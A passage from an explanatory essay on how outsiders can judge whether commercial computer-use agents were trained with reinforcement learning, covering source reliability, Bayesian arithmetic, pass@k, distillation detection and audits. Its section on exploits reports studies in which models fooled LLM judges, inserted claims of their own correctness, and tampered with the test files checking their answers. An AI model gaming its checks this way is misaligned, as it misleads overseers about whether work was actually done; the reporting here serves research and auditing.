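| 5 | Marketing page | The AWS post on the July 2025 preview of Nova Act | Names the product, but gives training half a sentence |
| 6 | Supplier's claim | Browserbase on its part in training Gemini | The supplier gains from the claim, and the developer hasn't confirmed it |
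| 7 | Patent | Anthropic's patent on recording users | Describes a method without stating that anyone used it |
| 8 | Press paraphrase | The Decoder on OpenAI's "web data" | Adds no evidence and can change the meaning |

A technical paper deserves the most weight because readers can check it for internal consistency. Such a check reveals the discrepancy in CUA-Gym's description of its algorithm. Papers may also report results for each training stage, as Lai and colleagues do but the Operator system card doesn't.

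The ranking also depends on who would be harmed by a false statement. A false sentence in OpenAI's own system card would harm OpenAI, because regulators, customers and its own staff read the card. Browserbase risks little by claiming that it helped train Gemini, because only Google could easily contradict the claim and Google has no strong reason to do so. A mistaken inference from a patent harms only the reader who makes it. A speaker in an interview risks some embarrassment, but listeners forgive memory errors, such as the one behind the conflicting counts of ChatGPT agent's virtual machines.

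The ranking can change for other questions. For example, the podcast ranks above OpenAI's system cards on what ChatGPT agent was rewarded for. A newspaper with its own sources inside a company would also rank well above one that rewrites a press release.

A source's tense and the product version it covers matter as much as the type of source. Amazon's early 2025 remarks on reinforcement learning described a plan, not how the preview model was trained. The Operator card covers the GPT-4o version, so applying its account of training to the later o3 version is a guess, even though both were called Operator.

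### An illustrative calculation

Some arithmetic helps to show how much a statement should change a reader's mind. All the numbers here are invented for illustration. Let $H$ be a claim about training and $E$ a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule in its odds form is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. For example, suppose the claim is that the developer used some reinforcement learning on computer-use tasks, and that the odds of this start out even. Suppose also that 60% of developers who had done this would say so in a system card, and that 6% of those who hadn't would publish a sentence that reads the same way, perhaps because the base model had learned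 mathematics by reinforcement learning. The ratio is then 10, which raises the odds to 10 to 1.

| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio of the new item | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Statement in the system card | 10 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| High benchmark score | 1.2 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| News article repeating the card | 1 | 12 to 1 | 92% |

The news article adds no evidence because a journalist copying the card would write the same thing whether or not the card was right. A reader who counted it as a second statement with a ratio of 10 would wrongly raise the probability to 99%.

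Now take a more specific claim, "the reward was a programmatic check of the outcome", and compare it with the alternative that a model judged screenshots. A developer would be about equally likely to write "we used reinforcement learning" in both cases. The ratio is close to 1, and the odds between the two kinds of reward stay where they were. (If they started even, the overall probability of a programmatic check does rise, from 25% to about 45%, but only because reinforcement learning of any kind has become more likely.)

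The result depends on both the starting odds and the ratio. Even odds may be too cautious, since *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes combining supervised learning and reinforcement learning as typical for such agents. Starting from 3 to 1, the card alone would raise the probability to 97%. But that description is based on published research systems, and companies may train their agents differently. A vaguer card with a ratio of 3 would raise even odds only to 75%.

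### Why a high score adds so little

Research on screen agents supports a ratio close to 1.2 for a benchmark score. *Agent-ScanKit* (2025) compared agents trained in different ways and found no clear advantage for those trained with reinforcement learning. Early agents trained only by imitation did badly, but later ones, with more data and larger models, often beat those trained with reinforcement learning.

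Reinforcement learning can also barely change a score. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) reports a run on 32 OSWorld tasks in which the training reward rose steadily while accuracy on the validation tasks barely moved. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), reinforcement learning after strong supervised training raised two models' scores at locating items on a screen from 58.2 to 62.1 and from 58.7 to 60.3. These gains are real, but they are small enough that a change of harness could hide them.

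A higher benchmark score doesn't show which reward was used in training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by coin toss, and its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 still rose noticeably, probably because the test problems were in its earlier training data. Given the first 60% of a problem, Qwen reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen did this for none of the problems. When Wu and colleagues trained and tested it on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

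The same thing could happen with a computer-use benchmark whose tasks have been online for years. An outsider who saw the score rise during training might credit a carefully built verifier, even though the model was mostly recalling solutions.

### One attempt against many

If scores are poor evidence, perhaps the pattern of successes is better. Researchers often measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

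$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model books a hotel correctly 10% of the time on a single attempt, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60%. Given 64 attempts, both versions succeed at least once more than 99% of the time, so the training has made the agent more reliable at something it could already do. If the trained model sometimes solves a task that the original never solves in 64 attempts, that suggests a new ability.

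*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent on problems it could already solve. On reasoning problems, the base models already produced correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts. If that held for all tasks, a product that was very consistent but never solved anything unusual would be a good candidate for having been trained with reinforcement learning.

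Reinforcement learning seems to expand the range of problems that agents can solve. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a model with 7 billion parameters. One learned by imitation from 200 worked examples, and the other by reinforcement learning on the same 200 questions, with a reward for an exactly correct answer. The original model and both trained versions each had 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five searches per attempt. Of 100 questions that needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality, the original model solved 77 at least once, the imitation version 73 and the reinforcement learning version 81. With only a few attempts, the original and the reinforcement learning version were practically tied.

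These differences are small. The reinforcement learning version solved five questions that the original never did, and the original solved one that the reinforcement learning version never did. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The evidence for a difference from imitation is stronger, because a split at least as uneven as the nine questions to one seen there would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But Zhai and colleagues built the worked examples from the dataset's annotations, and better examples might have done less damage. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that such curves change with the task and even with model size, and recommends interpreting them cautiously.

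All of these studies compare a trained model with the version before training, but outsiders testing a commercial agent can't do this because companies don't sell the earlier version. Without it, the pattern is hard to interpret. The phone agent that learned from Kimi K3 solves 67.2% of AndroidWorld tasks in one attempt and 79.3% in three. If every task were equally hard for it, three attempts would give about 96%, so its failures must be concentrated on certain tasks. This consistency doesn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible, because any benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks produces a similar pattern, and the agent's developers credit distillation for the improvement.

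Differences in consistency can also come from outside the model. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces them to randomness during execution, ambiguous instructions and variation in the agent's plans. A clearer prompt could therefore make an agent look as though it had been trained differently.

### How an agent recovers from mistakes

A more promising test compares single steps. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) put a small model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning in identical situations, sampled 16 next actions from each, and compared their average quality. They did this for a coding task, where unit tests could score each step, and for FrozenLake, a grid game where the best move can be computed.

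| Measure | Coding | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained version chose better, overall | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Situations where it chose better, just after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Tasks completed from an error, original model | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Tasks completed from an error, trained version | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained version was no better at an ordinary next step, but it was clearly better at recovering when something had gone wrong. This fits OpenAI's statement that reinforcement learning taught Operator's model to correct errors. Recovery takes extra steps, though, and when Zhu and colleagues lowered the limit on turns, the advantage shrank and on some tasks reversed. A benchmark with a low step limit could therefore fail to show the improvement from reinforcement learning.

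An outsider could try something similar with a commercial agent, for instance by moving the hotel calendar to June just before handing over the task. Good recovery would be only weak evidence of reinforcement learning, because demonstrations can teach it too. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes the general point that imitation can bring out behaviour the original model rarely or never showed, if the demonstrations come from a richer source. Also, neither task in the table involves a screen.

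### Exploits as fingerprints

The best behavioural evidence would be an odd habit that only makes sense as a way to fool a particular verifier. *Gaia2* (2026), which describes practice environments for agents, reports one. During reinforcement learning, the agent began to insert increasingly complicated code where a simple entry was expected, which overwhelmed the language model judging the results. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which its judge tended to accept. If a shipping product had a similar habit, training against a model judge would be by far the most likely cause.

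Products rarely show such exploits, because developers notice and fix them. The exploit in Gaia2 stopped after the team added a check on style. Even without a fix, two models trained with similar rewards can differ greatly in how often they exploit them. *OPD Before RL* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to two models, using a judge that scored answers against a list of criteria. One model had first been trained by ordinary imitation and the other by a form of distillation. By the end, 75.2% of the first model's answers contained claims that the answer was correct or compliant, compared with 1.7% of the second's. When the judge was told to ignore such claims, the first model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's hardly changed. An investigator who looked for these claims would have detected reinforcement learning only in the first model.

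Models can also pick up the habit of cheating from the examples they are fine-tuned on before reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles together with the file that tested their answers, so a model could either solve the puzzle or tamper with the test. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% happened to cheat. Several of these models then started cheating during reinforcement learning, and one reached a cheating rate of 96%. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, that same model almost never cheated during the same training.

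In this case, the model learned the exploit by imitating o4-mini, another company's model, and reinforcement learning then made the exploit more common. An outsider who found it in the finished model might wrongly blame the developer's own verifier. The model that had copied o4-mini rewrote the test, whereas one that learned to cheat by itself changed the puzzle's target number. That difference is a clue to where the exploit came from, but a tester could use it only by knowing how o4-mini tended to cheat.

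Finding no cheating tells the tester less still. If six out of eight models stay honest under reinforcement learning, and all models stay honest without it, then honest behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 0.75. That would lower even odds to 43%. (The figures come from one small puzzle environment, so the exact ratio won't carry over to booking sites.)

### Why behaviour can't pin down the reward

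Suppose an outsider could watch an agent forever. Even then, the reward function might remain ambiguous. One could add points for opening the hotel calendar and subtract the same number for leaving it. The total for a finished booking stays the same, so the best way to act does too, but the reward function has changed. In general, for a score $\Phi(s)$ attached to each state $s$ of the screen and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less, the rewards

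$$R(s,a,s') \quad\text{and}\quad R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

lead to the same behaviour, where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for one standard model of an agent, two rewards produce identical behaviour exactly when they differ in this way, or in how they spread an action's expected reward over its possible outcomes. An earlier paper, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), recalls an extreme example. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, unless one assumes that the agent would use all equally good actions.

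*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats the outputs of a model trained on human preferences as expert demonstrations and searches for a reward that would explain them. This can be useful for auditing, because the reward summarises what the model seems to favour. But the method would also find a reward that fits an agent trained purely by imitation, which involved no reward, so finding a reward isn't evidence that a product was trained with reinforcement learning.

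### Tests for distillation

Distillation leaves clearer traces than reinforcement learning does, at least in the laboratory. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a suspect model with an earlier version of itself. If the newer version finds one particular teacher's outputs much more predictable than the older version did, that teacher probably supplied training data. For an output $y$ that a candidate teacher gives to a prompt $x$, the score is

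$$f = \ell_{\text{old}}(x,y) - \ell_{\text{new}}(x,y)$$

where $\ell$ is the average surprise per token, so a high $f$ means that the newer model has moved towards the teacher. Among 19 students that the team distilled themselves, the method identified the right teacher almost perfectly. It also did so for seven publicly released models whose teacher was known to be DeepSeek-R1.

Deciding whether distillation had happened was harder. A threshold that was 85.5% accurate on the team's own models was only 53.6% accurate on the released ones, close to chance, although recalibrating it on similar models raised this to 92.9%. The method also needs the probabilities that the suspected model assigns to each token, and the teacher's written reasoning. When the researchers hid DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and kept only its answers, the identification rate fell to zero. Companies that sell computer-use agents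 usually hide both the token probabilities and the reasoning.

Two other approaches have similar limits. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) trains comparison models with and without the suspected teacher. It detected every distilled model at a 2% significance level, but tested only one pair of teacher and student families. The method in *Watermark Basins* (2026) needs only the suspect model's text, which would suit a closed product, but the teacher's owner must have put a hidden statistical mark in its outputs beforehand. These studies all test written answers, and it is an open question whether clicks on a booking form carry enough of a teacher's style for such methods to work. A positive result would also identify only the teacher, so the outsider would still have to find out how that model was trained.

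### What an auditor could check

Access to a model's weights from before and after training makes further checks possible. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning left 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights practically unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged in the models examined. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that imitation created many new features inside the models, while reinforcement learning created few.

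The tasks used in reinforcement learning can be hard to identify from the trained model. After supervised fine-tuning, a model predicts the solutions it trained on better than comparable ones it hasn't seen. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) measured this gap at 0.16 nats (a unit of surprise) after supervised fine-tuning and below 0.01 after reinforcement learning on the same problems. A standard test for leaked benchmark questions could therefore detect supervised fine-tuning on those questions but miss reinforcement learning on them. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) looks instead for reasoning that has become unusually uniform, and *LaRA* (2026) searches the model's internal representations.

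A regulator or hired auditor could run such tests on a commercial agent if the developer handed over the weights from before and after each training stage. But an auditor with that much access could ask for the training logs and reward programs, which would show more directly whether the agent was trained with reinforcement learning.

### How to write it up

A good sentence about training names the source, the model version and the stage of training, and claims no more than the source does. Three examples:

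| Status | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Known | "OpenAI states in its system card that it trained the January 2025 model behind Operator with supervised learning and reinforcement learning." |
| Probable | "OpenAI probably rewarded ChatGPT agent for completing tasks, since a member of the team said so in an interview, but its system card doesn't describe the reward." |
| Unknown | "Google has not said whether the post-training that produced Gemini 2.5 Computer Use included reinforcement learning on screen tasks." |

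The first sentence keeps "OpenAI states" because nobody outside the company has checked the claim. The second gives the reason for "probably", so a reader who distrusts interviews can discount it. In the third, it would be wrong to write "Google didn't use reinforcement learning". It would be equally wrong to write "Google presumably used it, as everyone does" without presenting that as a guess about the industry.

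A developer's silence is evidence against reinforcement learning only to the extent that a developer who had used it would have said so. In the invented example above, 60% of developers who had used reinforcement learning on computer tasks would say so, and 6% of the others would appear to. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 to 0.94, which lowers a 50% probability to 30%. If the industry were more secretive and the figures were 10% and 1%, a statement would still have a ratio of 10, but silence would have a ratio of 0.90 to 0.99 and would lower the probability only from 50% to 48%.

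Most documents on commercial agents give little detail about training. Leaving out reinforcement learning is stronger evidence against its use when a document describes every other stage of training in detail than when it covers training in a single phrase. Companies revise their documents, so a statement about an omission also needs a date, as in "As of October 2025, Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use gave no training algorithm, which is weak evidence either way."
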